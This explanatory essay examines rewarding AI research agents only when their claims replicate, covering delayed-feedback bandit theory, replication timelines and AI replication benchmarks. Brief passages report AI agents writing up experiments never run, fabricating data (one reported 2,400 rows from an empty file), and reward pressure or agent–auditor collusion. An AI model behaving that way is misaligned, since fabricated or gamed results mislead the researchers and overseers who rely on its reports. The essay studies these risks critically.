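# How late replication results slow a research agent's learning

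## Paying a research agent only when its claims replicate

A replication-gated reward is one that a research agent receives for a scientific claim only after an independent team has repeated the study and reached the same result. A research agent is an AI system that chooses research questions, runs studies and reports its findings, and each finding that another team could test counts as one claim. In human science, journals, funders and employers usually reward a finding when it appears, and any replication comes later.

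An agent could learn from such rewards by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and shifts towards those that earn higher rewards. Replication can take months or years, and in the meantime the agent goes on making claims without knowing how the earlier ones fared. There is mathematical work on learning from delayed feedback, but no published experiment seems to have trained a research agent on real replication results, so that work applies to research agents only by analogy.

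### How a false claim wins a reward at publication

Take an agent that studies how crops survive drought. It can work in three directions, and the figures below are invented.

| Direction | Share of claims that journals accept | Share that other laboratories replicate |
|---|---|---|
| Light schedules | 50% | 70% |
| Soil bacteria | 60% | 50% |
| Seed coatings | 80% | 40% |

If the agent earns its reward when a paper is accepted, it drifts towards seed coatings, because they earn it more reward. Publishing more will not correct the mistake, because the agent observes only acceptance. The agent does not have to fabricate anything to get a paper accepted. It can run twenty defensible analyses of the same field trial and report the one with the clearest effect, and a referee will see one sound analysis. A second laboratory that repeats the trial with fresh plants cannot choose its result in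 the same way.

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an adversarial test in which agents wrote up experiments that nobody had run, and language-model reviewers accepted as many as 82% of the papers. It also cites an audit in which a checker detected problems with 53.7% accuracy from the manuscript alone and 81.5% accuracy with the code and logs as well. The paper's own contribution is a game-theoretic model of authors and reviewers. With illustrative numbers, a community that slides into superficial reviewing accepts the same number of papers as before, but the scientific value of what it accepts falls from 0.65 to 0.39 per submission.

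It is less clear how often agents misreport when left to themselves. For *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) built 33 tasks that could not be completed honestly, so the only correct answer was to admit failure. Of 231 runs across seven models, 15.6% ended in plain misconduct, and 34.2% ended in either misconduct or flawed work. Where data were missing, all seven models invented some. One model received a sensor file with nine column headings and no rows, reported 2,400 rows, and wrote a maintenance schedule for pumps that did not exist. Removing the pressure to finish from the prompt cut undisclosed fabrication from 20.6% to 3.2%, though the models invented data just as often. Because these tasks are traps, the rates are weak evidence about ordinary research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies of ordinary machine-learning research,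 in which a review of the agents' code and raw model calls found no sign of hidden or misrepresented results. The agents started with marketable claims and dropped them for negative ones. Neither paper trained an agent on acceptance, which is the practice that raises the concern about misreporting.

### The escrow proposal from Google DeepMind

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a 2026 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and five colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes how a market could withhold payment until a replication succeeds. In the economy it describes, AI agents would trade data, ideas and laboratory time with one another and with people.

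Suppose the crop agent announces that a seed coating doubles survival in drought, and licence fees start to come in. A smart contract, a program that moves money when set conditions are met, diverts part of the fees into escrow, where the agent cannot reach them. The market then issues a replication bounty, which pays an independent laboratory to test the claim, and specialised auditing agents design the protocol. If the laboratory reproduces the result, the contract releases the full escrow. If not, the shared record of findings changes, and everyone who has built on the claim gets an automatic notice.

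The agent and its auditor could cheat by agreeing to report a false success and splitting the money. To prevent this, Tomašev and colleagues propose choosing auditors by a cryptographic lottery, hiding the agent's identity from them, and having each auditor commit to a result before seeing anyone else's. Offenders would lose their reputation, their permissions and a deposit. Another difficulty is what the paper calls the oracle problem, which arises because a contract has no access to a greenhouse and must rely on someone's report of what grew there. Tomašev and colleagues suggest using laboratory instruments that sign their measurements cryptographically, with extra monitoring against tampered sensors.

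This is an incomplete proposal. The passage on escrow doesn't specify the share of revenue to lock, the time limit, or who receives the money when a replication fails. A failed replication is also weaker evidence than it looks because, as the same paper points out, contamination or equipment drift can cause a null result. A successful replication shows that a claim holds up, but not that it is worth knowing. Liu and colleagues, who propose their own replication market, want any pilot to check whether easily testable, incremental claims crowd out difficult and important ones.

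The escrow also holds back money rather than a training signal, and the two work differently. A company that runs a research agent can read the contract, foresee that it won't be paid for false claims, and change what the agent does on the first day. A learning algorithm changes only when rewards arrive, unless someone builds in that foresight.

### Whether anyone has built such a scheme

Apparently no one has rewarded a research agent only when its claims replicate, though parts of such a system exist. The nearest platform is Traxia, a publishing system for AI agents that Dogah (2026) specifies in *Traxia* and has partly prototyped. Each paper's score is 40% stated confidence, 35% replication record and 25% completeness of the reasoning trace. A paper that no one has tried to replicate gets a neutral 0.5 for its record, so a first successful replication adds 0.175 to the score and a failure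 subtracts the same amount. An untested paper can still score 0.825 out of 1, so the system rewards replication but doesn't withhold all credit until it happens. Agents would also stake their reputation, but that part is still only a design, and Dogah reports no empirical results.

*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) requires anyone who endorses or criticises a paper to put up a stake. The stake stays in escrow until slow-arriving evidence has accumulated, namely recognition from unconnected researchers and replication reports "when there are any". But the author's reward does not depend on this stake.

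Among human researchers, *A New Mechanism to Alleviate the Crises of Confidence in Science* analyses an arrangement in which scholars seek independent replications before they submit to a journal, and demonstrates it on a public-goods experiment. Koellinger, Iman and Raijmakers, in *A Crowdfunding Mechanism for Replication Studies*, announce a DeSci Labs scheme to let the public pay for replications, which would supply the bounty without the escrow. An older idea is to pay first and refund the money if replication fails. Academe Blog's *Big Pharma, "Money-Back Guarantees," and Academic Freedom* (2016) quotes, with disapproval, a suggestion that universities refund industry partners when the universities' data fail to replicate.

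Survey evidence also supports this. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) coded 24 working research systems, mostly in computing and machine learning. Nine ran a closed loop, using their own results to decide what to do next. Of those nine, seven only re-ran steps mechanically, and one claimed a validated check that no outsider had confirmed. The remaining one had an externally validated check but predates language-model agents. The survey's second coder agreed less often on autonomy than on simpler items, so the exact counts are uncertain, but a system that waits for another team's replication would have been hard to miss.

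### What learning costs when verdicts are immediate

Bandit theory provides a baseline for measuring how much the wait for replication slows learning. The name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines, each with one arm and an unknown payout rate, and has to find the best machine while paying to play. For the crop agent, each of the K = 3 directions is an arm, and each claim is one round of learning. The verdict from independent replication is 1 if the claim replicates and 0 if it does not. For now, we assume it arrives at once.

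Write $\mu_a$ for the replication rate of direction $a$ and $\mu^*$ for the best rate, here 0.7. The gap $\Delta_a = \mu^* - \mu_a$ is 0.2 for soil bacteria and 0.3 for seed coatings. Regret is the expected reward lost, over $T$ claims, compared with always choosing the best direction:

$$R(T) = T\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{a_t}\Big] = \sum_a \Delta_a\,\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)]$$

where $a_t$ is the direction of claim $t$ and $N_a(T)$ counts the claims made in direction $a$. Over 10,000 claims, light schedules alone would yield 7,000 replications on average. An agent that splits its work evenly gets about 5,333, a regret of 1,667. The agent that chases journal acceptance and settles on seed coatings has a regret of 3,000, and the figure goes on growing by 0.3 with every claim.

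A learner can do far better by keeping a confidence bound for each direction, a limit that the true rate is very unlikely to exceed given the verdicts so far. After $n$ verdicts with an observed success rate $\hat\mu$, one such bound is

$$U = \hat\mu + \sqrt{\frac{\log T}{n}}$$

and, by a standard inequality, the true rate lies above it with probability at most $1/T^2$. Suppose 40 of the first 100 seed-coating claims replicate. With $T$ = 10,000 the added margin is 0.30, so the bound stands at 0.70, and seed coatings could still be as good as light schedules. After 400 verdicts at the same success rate the margin is 0.15 and the bound 0.55. The learner's rule is to make its next claim in whichever direction has the highest bound, which sends it to directions that look good and to directions it knows little about.

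The regret of this rule follows in a few steps. The bound of the best direction almost always stays at or above its true rate, $\mu^*$. A poorer direction gets chosen only if its own bound climbs that high. Its observed rate may overshoot the true rate by one margin, and the bound adds a second, so the choice can fall on it only while two margins cover the gap: $2\sqrt{\log T/n} \ge \Delta_a$. That gives $n \le 4\log T/\Delta_a^2$. Each of those claims costs $\Delta_a$ in expected reward, and allowing for the rare cases in which a bound fails,

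$$R(T) \le \sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0}\left(\frac{4\log T}{\Delta_a} + 3\Delta_a\right)$$

For the crop agent, the right-hand side is about 309 at 10,000 claims and about 385 at 100,000. The logarithm appears because a wrong conclusion could spoil all $T$ claims, so the learner has to reduce its chance of error to around $1/T$, and the evidence this takes grows as $\log T$. The gap is in the denominator because telling apart two rates half as far apart takes four times as many verdicts, each of which adds half as much loss.

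### From months to claims

Nothing in these formulas refers to a calendar. The delay $d$ of a verdict is the number of further claims the agent makes before it arrives, and it comes from the lag $L$ in months and the agent's speed $m$ in claims per month:

$$d = m \times L$$

A laboratory that makes one claim a month and waits a year for each replication result has a delay of 12, meaning it makes 12 claims before learning whether the first one replicated. Yang and colleagues mention an automated system called FARS that finished 100 papers in 228 hours, at about $1,040 each. At that rate, it would produce roughly 320 papers a month. With one claim per paper and the same year's wait, its delay would be about 3,840.

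The agent's speed does not change the fraction of its claims made before the first verdict, though. Over a horizon of $H$ months, the agent makes $T = mH$ claims, so $d/T = L/H$. At 320 claims a month, it takes about 31 months to make 10,000 claims, and it has already made 38% of them when the first verdict arrives. A slower agent working for the same 31 months also gets no verdicts in its first year. The faster agent's loss, counted in claims, is much larger, even though the delay adds to the regret only once in theorems for stable replication rates.

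The formula assumes that the lag stays the same as the agent speeds up. Tomašev and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. They point out that generating ideas takes almost no resources, while experiments still need equipment, volunteers and, for a drought-resistant crop, one or more growing seasons. If laboratories can replicate 100 claims a month and the agent produces 320, then after six months 1,320 claims are in the queue, and a new one waits about 13 extra months before anyone starts to replicate it.

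### Late rewards and stale rewards

So far the learner has chosen among research directions whose replication rates don't change, so a late verdict is as useful as a prompt one once it arrives. If claims about light schedules replicate 70% of the time both this year and next, a verdict next year on one of this year's claims still adds one observation of the same rate.

When a language model trains on replication verdicts, the rewards change its weights, which make up its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. In the simplest method, an action followed by a verdict of 1 becomes more probable, and a verdict of 0 changes nothing. This method assumes that the current policy produced the action. A stale reward breaks that assumption because it arrives after the policy that produced the action has changed.

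A late verdict is stale only if the agent's policy has been updated since it made the claim. Suppose the crop agent trains once a month, only on verdicts, and every verdict takes twelve months. Its weights don't change during the first year, so the first batch of verdicts, in month 13, trains the same policy that made the claims. The next batch arrives one update late. From month 25 onwards, every verdict has a policy lag of twelve updates.

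Suppose also that the agent tested seed coatings in pots for 30% of its claims in its early months, and now does so for 2%. The verdicts arriving now reflect the old mix, in which the share of pot studies was fifteen times what it is today. An importance weight, the new probability divided by the old, can correct for this by multiplying each pot-study verdict by about 0.07. Weighting can't make up for the missing verdicts on field trials, which the agent has since learned to run and nobody has replicated yet. Training also breaks the bandit model's assumption that replication rates are fixed. As the agent gets better at designing seed-coating studies, a larger share of them replicate, but the verdicts it receives still describe its work from a year ago.

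## How long replications take, and how many never finish

Replications in laboratory biology take longer than the one year assumed in the examples so far. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2020, tried to repeat selected experiments from influential cancer papers. A replication took 197 weeks on average, or about 45 months. The project seems to be the only large replication project that has published how long each stage took.

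### Six phases of a cancer replication

Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, describe the process, which began when the project picked a paper published between 2010 and 2012. The team wrote a Registered Report, a plan of the experiments and the analysis, and referees at the journal *eLife* had to accept it before laboratory work could start. Commercial or university laboratories then ran the experiments. The team analysed the data, wrote up the result and sent it to the journal, which asked its referees to ignore whether the original finding had held up.

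| Phase | Papers entering | Mean (weeks) | Median (weeks) | Middle half (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the experiments and writing the plan | 53 | 30 | 31 | 21–37 |
| Peer review of the plan | 32 | 19 | 18 | 15–24 |
| Preparing the experiments | 29 | 12 | 3 | 0–11 |
| Running the experiments | 29 | 90 | 88 | 44–127 |
| Analysing the data and writing up | 29 at most | 24 | 23 | 7–32 |
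| Peer review of the results | 18 | 22 | 18 | 15–26 |
| Whole process | | 197 | 181 | 102–257 |

Each figure in the bottom row is the sum of the figures above it. The 197-week total is the time a replication would take if it went through every phase at that phase's average pace. It isn't the average for one fixed group of papers, because 53 papers entered the design phase and 18 reached the final review. Some of the averages may also rest on fewer papers than the table suggests, because an abandoned paper never finished the phase it was in.

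The range of 102 to 257 weeks has a similar problem. A replication would finish in 102 weeks only if all six phases took their fast-quartile times. If a paper's speed in one phase were unrelated to its speed in the next, the middle half of replications would fall within a range roughly 90 weeks wide instead of 155. If slow papers are slow throughout, the published range is about right.

Laboratory work took up almost half of the total time, partly because the approved protocols often failed. Of the 76 experiments that laboratories started, 51 needed changes, and the laboratories made all the necessary changes in only 21. In one test of a cancer drug, mice could receive the drug only after the light from their tagged tumour cells reached a set level. The tumours grew, but the light never reached that level. The laboratory selected brighter cells, ran a pilot study to find new timings, and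 repeated the experiment.

Other delays had little to do with biology. The typical laboratory needed three weeks to prepare, but a few waited so much longer that the mean was 12 weeks, above the upper quartile. In one replication, the original authors agreed to share a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, but after more than a year the institutions still had not settled the transfer agreement, so the replicators made the plasmid themselves.

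A research agent could probably avoid some of this. None of the 193 experiments the project selected had a published description complete enough to design a replication from, but an agent could release its full protocol and raw data with every claim. A scheme that based the reward on the laboratory's result could also save 41 weeks by skipping both rounds of journal review. That would still leave 156 weeks, or three years, if nothing else changed.

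A laboratory that makes one claim a month would make 45 more before an average verdict came back. An agent working at the speed of FARS, the automated system that would produce roughly 320 papers a month, would make about 14,500 more. In the earlier example, such an agent took 31 months to make 10,000 claims, so with the average cancer-biology wait it would finish all of them before receiving any verdicts.

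### What happened to the 193 planned experiments

The project completed 50 of the 193 experiments, about 26%. Most of the losses came before any laboratory work. The project dropped 83 experiments after corresponding with the original authors, and another 13 before it submitted a plan. It lost ten more during peer review, where the journal rejected two plans and the team gave up on a third plan because of the resources the revisions would take. That left 87 experiments with an accepted plan. Laboratories never started 11 of them and started but didn't finish another 26.

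The correspondence mattered because replicators needed details and materials that only the original authors had. For 32% of the experiments, the authors gave no help or did not reply. Because money and time were limited, the project also stopped some viable experiments that were near the start of the design phase so that it could finish others that were further along.

A companion paper by Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project*, covers the 11 papers whose accepted replication plans the project did not complete. Four of the replications produced no results, two produced only preliminary ones, and in the other five the laboratories completed some of the experiments. One of the two with preliminary results concerned lung cancer cells that survive a high dose of a drug. The original study reported that about 0.3%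 of cells survived, but in the replication about 6% survived at the same dose and about 1% at ten times that dose. It was unclear which dose would be a fair test, and the team moved on to other experiments.

Another replication needed at least 80% of the tumour cells to carry a particular gene before a mouse experiment could go ahead. The laboratory tried new cells, new plasmids and changes the original authors suggested, but never reached 80%.

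In both cases the claim remains untested. Errington and colleagues point out that this kind of trouble can still be a sign that the original method could not have produced the reported result, so whether a replication finishes may depend on what its result would have been. The agent cannot tell a result that will never come from one that is late, so unfinished replications slow its learning.

The share of replications that finish also limits how the delay can be summarised. The delay quantile $d(q)$ is the delay within which a fraction $q$ of verdicts has arrived. About three-quarters of the 193 planned experiments never produced a verdict, so $d(0.25)$ is finite but $d(0.5)$ is infinite. Of the 76 experiments that laboratories began, 66% finished, so for these the median delay is finite but $d(0.7)$ is infinite. The average of 197 weeks probably also understates how long the abandoned experiments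 would have taken, because the project weighed time and cost when deciding what to stop.

A research agent would make the money problem worse. Each completed cancer replication cost about $53,000, roughly fifty times what FARS spent on a paper. Replicating 320 claims a month at that price would cost about $17 million a month. Replications in other fields may be much cheaper, but where they cost this much, most of a fast agent's claims would probably never be replicated.

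### The SCORE project in the social sciences

In the social and behavioural sciences, a larger share of replications finish. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The work was part of SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Teams had started work on 198 papers, so 17% of those papers had no completed replication. The share without one was 11% in economics and in psychology, and 36% in sociology, though each field except psychology had fewer than 50 papers.

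A replication counted as started once a team had begun to draft its preregistration, the public plan of the study. This excludes any of the 1,500 eligible papers for which the organisers never found a team. In the cancer project, the nearest equivalent to the number started is between the 53 papers that entered the design phase and the 32 whose plans went to the journal. Twenty-three papers eventually had at least one completed experiment, so between 28% and 57% had none. The share lost is still higher in cancer biology, but the gap is smaller than the 74% figure for experiments would suggest.

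*Reproducibility isn't everything* (Hochstrasser, 2026) describes SCORE as a seven-year project, though no single claim waited that long. The organisers ran many replications in parallel, in two phases, and reported them together at the end. *Nature* received the main manuscript in March 2025 and published it in April 2026, so review and publication took 13 months of the seven years. A team that finished in 2020 had its answer more than five years before the article came out, and an agent could have learned from it immediately.

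It is harder to tell how long a single SCORE replication took, because the main results give the number of replications but not their durations. Center for Open Science's *The SCORE Project* (2019), the call for collaborators, scheduled the first phase, including preparing and assigning the replications, for April 2019 to April 2020, so each replication had to fit within a year. The first phase eventually supplied 139 of the 164 completed papers, but the programme was still recruiting in February 2022, when Economist Writing Every Day's *SCORE Replications* (2022) passed on a final call for teams, at $3,000 to $7,800 per replication.

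That call was for replications that use existing data from outside the original study. Of the 164 completed papers, 66 were replicated this way, and teams collected new data for the other 98. Using existing data removes the step that took longest in cancer biology, so these replications were probably quicker, but that is a guess. To measure this, one could start with the programme's searchable registry, which holds hundreds of registrations for individual studies, according to Center for Open Science's *SCORE* pages. The gap between each registration and its final report would give the distribution of delays that the theorems require.

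### Replications by AI agents

An AI agent can attempt to replicate a computational paper in an hour, but most such attempts test less than a replication verdict covers. Errington and colleagues distinguish reproducibility, getting the same result from the same data and analysis, from replicability, which requires new data. The distinction is less clear in machine learning, where an agent that retrains a model gets new results, though often on the original study's benchmark data.

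The fastest tests with a known time limit are in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026). Its task set, Replica, contains 310 tasks from 100 papers in machine learning and AI for science. In each task, the agent receives a paper with one results figure blacked out and has 60 minutes, with a seventh of one graphics processor, to run the experiment and draw the figure. If the full experiment won't fit, the agent runs the most faithful smaller version it can. A language model then spends 10 minutes examining the code, the agent's working and the original figure. It scores whatever the agent has produced when time runs out, so every attempt gets a grade.

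Falck and colleagues used these grades to train Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model that directs a much larger coding agent, by reinforcement learning. Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and on 60% of tasks from AI-for-science papers that it hadn't trained on. One task was to replicate an experiment on whether skills that an agent learns while exploring a game carry over to new challenges. In its best attempt, Claude wrote the skills by hand and so didn't test the claim, whereas Faraday ran the learning stage.

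Faraday is rewarded for replicating other people's findings, but nothing in its training depends on whether its own claims hold up in later tests. The grading also treats the original paper as correct. Two of the five criteria are how closely the new figure matches the old one and how well the result supports the paper's claim, so an agent that ran a careful experiment and found the claim to be false would presumably lose marks on both.

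It is unclear how far to trust the judge. Its rankings agreed with those of experts at 0.19, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Two experts agreed with each other at only 0.30. Falck and colleagues had picked tasks on which their judge disagreed with a simpler one, so these figures may be lower than on a random sample. Two runs of the judge on the same attempts agreed at 0.66, so it is more consistent than the experts. That consistency helps training but doesn't make the judge's rankings accurate.

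*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is a stricter test, and agents often failed it. It used 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference and fixed in advance which result to reproduce, what would count as success, and how many hours of processor time the agent could use. A separate language model judged the logs and output files and ignored the agent's own account. The best agent reproduced 41% of papers when the original authors had released code, data and trained weights. The best result fell to 27% when the agent had to train the model itself, and to 15% when it had to write the code. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write out the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

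By contrast, *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) describes twelve attempts, three on each of four papers, all of which finished even though the agent could not use the authors' code. The gap between this result and 15% probably comes from the choice of papers and from the judging. Finishing meant passing the workflow's own checks on 158 targets that the agent had recorded, some of which needed a computing cluster.

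Progress since the first benchmarks is hard to measure because each one uses different papers and judges. On PaperBench, an early test of replicating machine-learning papers from scratch, the best agent scored 21% in early 2025. On a subset, it scored 27% and human researchers scored 41%, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). The same survey covers two newer tests outside computing. No agent reproduced a physics paper from start to finish on PRBench, and agents matched the published results on a minority of the tasks in NatureBench, which are taken from *Nature* and its sister journals. Falck and colleagues cite a concurrent task set by Liu and others that covers 65 papers in astrophysics, medicine, social science and computer science, and judges each claim in a paper against experiments that the agent runs.

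Social science benchmarks differ mostly in what the agent receives. According to Falck and colleagues, *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent the original authors' code to run and questions to answer about the paper. That can catch an error in the code, but it can't show whether the finding would hold for other people. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) is closer to an independent test because the agent doesn't receive the new data that the replication needs. It has 39 cases from social and behavioural science. Besides the final outcome, it grades 3,128 checkpoints across three stages of the work, so an agent can earn partial credit for an unfinished attempt. Neither benchmark covers recruiting new participants, the step that an agent can't speed up by computing faster.

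### What a fast but unreliable verdict would cost

Someone who runs a research agent might accept less reliable verdicts to avoid waiting several years. Suppose an AI replicator confirms 41% of the true claims it tests, RECLAIM's best rate, and never confirms a false one. The crop agent's directions would then appear to replicate at 0.29, 0.21 and 0.16 instead of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. The gap between light schedules and soil bacteria would shrink from 0.2 to 0.08, so the agent would need about six times as many verdicts to tell them apart.

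For an agent that plans 10,000 claims, the formula in the previous section allows up to about 920 claims on soil bacteria with perfect verdicts and up to about 5,500 with these unreliable ones. At 320 claims a month, that is 17 months of output instead of three. If the alternative is a 45-month wait, the unreliable verdicts are still better.

That conclusion depends on the replicator missing true claims equally often in every direction. RECLAIM gives a reason to doubt this, because the best agent's success fell from 41% to 15% when the authors had released no code. Suppose the same happened for light schedules and soil bacteria, while seed-coating claims came with everything the replicator needed. Light schedules would appear to replicate at 0.7 × 0.15, or about 0.11, soil bacteria at 0.5 × 0.15, or about 0.08, and seed coatings at 0.4 × 0.41, or about 0.16. The agent would settle on seed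 coatings, the worst of the three directions, and more verdicts would make it more certain of that choice.

### Waits by field

The table gives measured lags in calendar time where a project has published them. The cancer-biology lag runs from the selection of a paper to the acceptance of the results. The replications by AI agents involve no new laboratory work or human participants.

| Field and replicator | Typical lag | Longest waits | Share never finished |
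|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer biology, human laboratories | 181 to 197 weeks (about 42 to 45 months) | The slow quartiles of the six phases add up to 257 weeks (59 months); single longest wait not known | 74% of experiments selected; 34% of experiments started |
| Social and behavioural science, human teams (SCORE) | Not known; the plan for the first phase allowed up to a year | Not known; about six years at the very most, from the project's launch to the submission of its results | 17% of papers started |
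| Machine learning and AI for science, AI agents (Replica) | One hour at most | Less than eight hours, by estimate, in a trial of eight larger experiments | None, because the judge grades partial work |

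## Theorems for stable replication rates: the delay is paid for once

If each direction's replication rate stays constant, a research agent loses a fixed number of replicated claims by waiting for verdicts, however long it works. Bandit theorists call this constant-rate case the stochastic setting. The theorems below also assume that the length of the wait is independent of whether the claim replicates.

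Suppose the crop agent now has ten directions (K = 10). Claims about light schedules replicate 70% of the time, and claims in the other nine directions replicate 50% of the time. The agent makes 20 claims a month for 60 months, or 1,200 in all. Every verdict takes six months, so the delay is 120 claims.

The agent makes its first 120 claims without any verdicts. If it knows nothing else about the directions, no rule can do better on average than choosing at random. A random choice loses 0.2 expected replications nine times out of ten, or 0.18 per claim on average, so the agent loses about 22 replicated claims during the wait. After that, one verdict arrives for each new claim, and even after ten years of work the agent is still 120 verdicts behind an agent that gets its verdicts at once.

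The delay only adds a term to the regret when replication rates are stable, whereas it multiplies the regret when rates can change arbitrarily. If a six-month wait doubled the regret, for example, the extra loss would keep growing as the agent made more claims.

### A queue of verdicts for each direction

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, proved this with a method that works for any learning algorithm designed for immediate verdicts. They give each direction a queue that holds the verdicts the algorithm hasn't used yet, and then proceed as follows:

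1. The algorithm picks a direction.
2. If that direction's queue holds a verdict, the algorithm receives it and picks again. The agent makes no new claim.
3. If the queue is empty, the agent makes a claim in that direction, and keeps making claims there until one of the direction's verdicts arrives.

Every queue starts empty. If the algorithm picks soil bacteria, the agent makes about 120 claims about them before the first verdict comes back. The remaining verdicts arrive one by one and stay in the queue until the algorithm picks soil bacteria again.

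Because the rates are stable, a verdict on one soil-bacteria claim is as informative as a verdict on any other. The algorithm therefore gets the same kind of evidence as it would without a delay, and its choices have the same expected regret. The only extra regret comes from claims the agent makes beyond those choices.

To count these for soil bacteria, consider the last claim the agent makes there. It makes that claim because the queue is empty, which means the algorithm has used every soil-bacteria verdict so far and wants one more. The agent's claims can exceed the algorithm's choices only by the number of verdicts still outstanding. Adding up the directions gives

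$$R(T) \le R_0(T) + \sum_a \Delta_a\,\mathbb{E}[G_a]$$

where $R_0(T)$ is the algorithm's regret without delay and $G_a$ is the largest number of verdicts on direction $a$ that are outstanding at any one time.

With a constant delay, $G_a$ is at most $d$, so the added term is at most $d$ times the sum of the gaps. Theorists usually simplify this to $Kd$ because no gap is larger than 1. If delays vary at random, their average replaces $d$. A claim made $s$ claims ago is still outstanding if its delay is longer than $s$, and adding up the probabilities of this over all $s$ gives the average delay. The peak number of outstanding claims is somewhat higher than the average. For an average delay of 120 over 1,200 claims, Joulani and colleagues' upper bound on the expected peak is about 194.

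In the example, the added term is 9 × 0.2 × 120 = 216. An agent that chose at random for all 60 months would also lose 216 replications on average, so the bound does not guarantee that the agent in the example learns anything useful.

Storing the queues takes memory. Joulani and colleagues proved the same added term for a simpler method without queues, in which the agent follows the confidence-bound rule from the first section but computes the bounds only from verdicts that have arrived.

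### How an optimistic rule can pay for several waits

Only 120 verdicts can be outstanding at once, yet the figure of 216 allows for 120 in each of the nine poorer directions. An agent could reach that total by building up outstanding claims in one direction after another. Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues showed in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (2021) that the confidence-bound rule sometimes does something close to this. Under this rule, usually called UCB for upper confidence bound, the agent makes one claim in each direction and then always picks the direction with the highest bound. The bound is the highest rate that the evidence allows, so theorists describe the rule as optimistic.

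A direction's bound falls only when new verdicts on it arrive. Suppose the first seed-coating claim replicates, which ties seed coatings with the best direction, and the agent breaks ties by working down a list that starts with seed coatings. The agent keeps making seed-coating claims for six months, until a failed replication arrives and the bound drops. It then moves to the next direction that was lucky with its first claim and spends six months there too. The agent loses 24 replicated claims in each of these stretches.

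The proof uses a case in which the best direction always replicates and the others replicate half the time. With a fixed probability, at least a quarter of the directions tie with the best one after their first claims, and the agent works through them, making $d$ claims in each. The average loss is therefore on the order of $Kd$.

In the example, $Kd$ is 1,200, the agent's whole horizon. But "on the order of" leaves out constants, and the constant in this proof is only 1/160, partly because the argument relies on an event that it guarantees in only about one run in twenty. The theorem shows that UCB's loss from delay can grow with the number of directions, even though the wait itself doesn't, but it doesn't show that the crop agent would waste five years.

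### Successive elimination

An agent can avoid this by taking the directions in turn. Lancewicki and colleagues analysed an older method called successive elimination:

1. Start with all ten directions active.
2. Make one claim in each active direction.
3. Read any verdicts that have arrived, and compute a lower and an upper confidence bound for each direction: its observed rate minus and plus $\sqrt{2\log T/n}$, where $n$ is its number of verdicts.
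4. Drop any direction whose upper bound is below another direction's lower bound, then return to step 2.

While the agent waits, it has verdicts on the way for every active direction, so a single wait serves them all. The proof makes this precise. With high probability, every true rate stays inside its interval, so the agent never drops the best direction. A poorer direction survives only while its interval overlaps the best direction's. With about equal numbers of verdicts on each, that requires

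$$\Delta_a \le 4\sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n}}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n \le \frac{32\log T}{\Delta_a^2}$$

Once the agent has made enough claims to settle the question, it must wait $d$ more claims for the last of the verdicts. It spreads those $d$ claims evenly over the $k$ directions still active, so the poorer direction gets only $d/k$ of them. If the agent drops directions one at a time, $k$ falls from $K$ to 2, and the total number of extra claims in poor directions is at most

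$$d\left(\frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{K-1} + \dots + \frac{1}{2}\right) \le d\log K$$

A finer argument removes the $\log K$. It groups the directions by the size of their gaps, each group having gaps about half as large as the one before. By the time the agent is waiting to drop a direction with a small gap, it has already dropped those with large gaps, so each claim made during the wait costs less. Every wait costs about half as much as the previous one, and together they cost no more than a few times $d$. With the constants included, Lancewicki and colleagues get

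$$R(T) \le \sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0}\frac{325\log T}{\Delta_a} + 4d$$

In the example, $d$ is 120 claims, a tenth of the horizon, just as the six-month lag is a tenth of the 60 months of work. Every replication result arrives 120 claims late, including the one that settles the choice. Since all nine poorer directions have the same gap, the agent would tend to drop them at about the same time, and it would lose 0.18 × 120, or about 22 replications, to the delay. This is the same loss as in the blind start, counted once.

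A cleverer rule cannot avoid this kind of loss either. Lancewicki and colleagues proved that any algorithm that performs reasonably well on every problem must, on some arrangement of the directions, lose at least half the average gap times the delay (about 11 replications here), in addition to what it loses while gathering evidence.

The theorems don't settle which rule would do better for this agent, because their constants are so far apart. In simulations with 20 directions, UCB had lower regret than successive elimination when delays were short. UCB's regret rose steadily with the delay, while elimination's hardly changed, and elimination became the better rule at a delay of around 200. With ten directions and a delay of 120, UCB would probably still be the better choice.

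A third method, Thompson sampling, may be better than both in practice. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each direction's replication rate, draws a rate at random from each, makes its next claim in the direction with the highest draw, and updates the distributions when verdicts arrive. The random draws spread its claims across promising directions during the wait, so a tie is less likely to keep it on one direction for six months.

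Wu and Wager (2022), in *Thompson Sampling with Unrestricted Delays*, studied unmodified Thompson sampling and found that it often beat several variants of UCB in simulations, some with 20 directions. Their proven bound on the loss from delay still grows in proportion to the number of directions, and they don't know whether a better proof would remove that dependence.

### Verdicts that never arrive

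So far, we have assumed that every verdict takes the same time. Real replications take varying amounts of time, and some are never finished, which makes the average delay infinite. Lancewicki and colleagues therefore replaced the average with the delay quantile $d(q)$.

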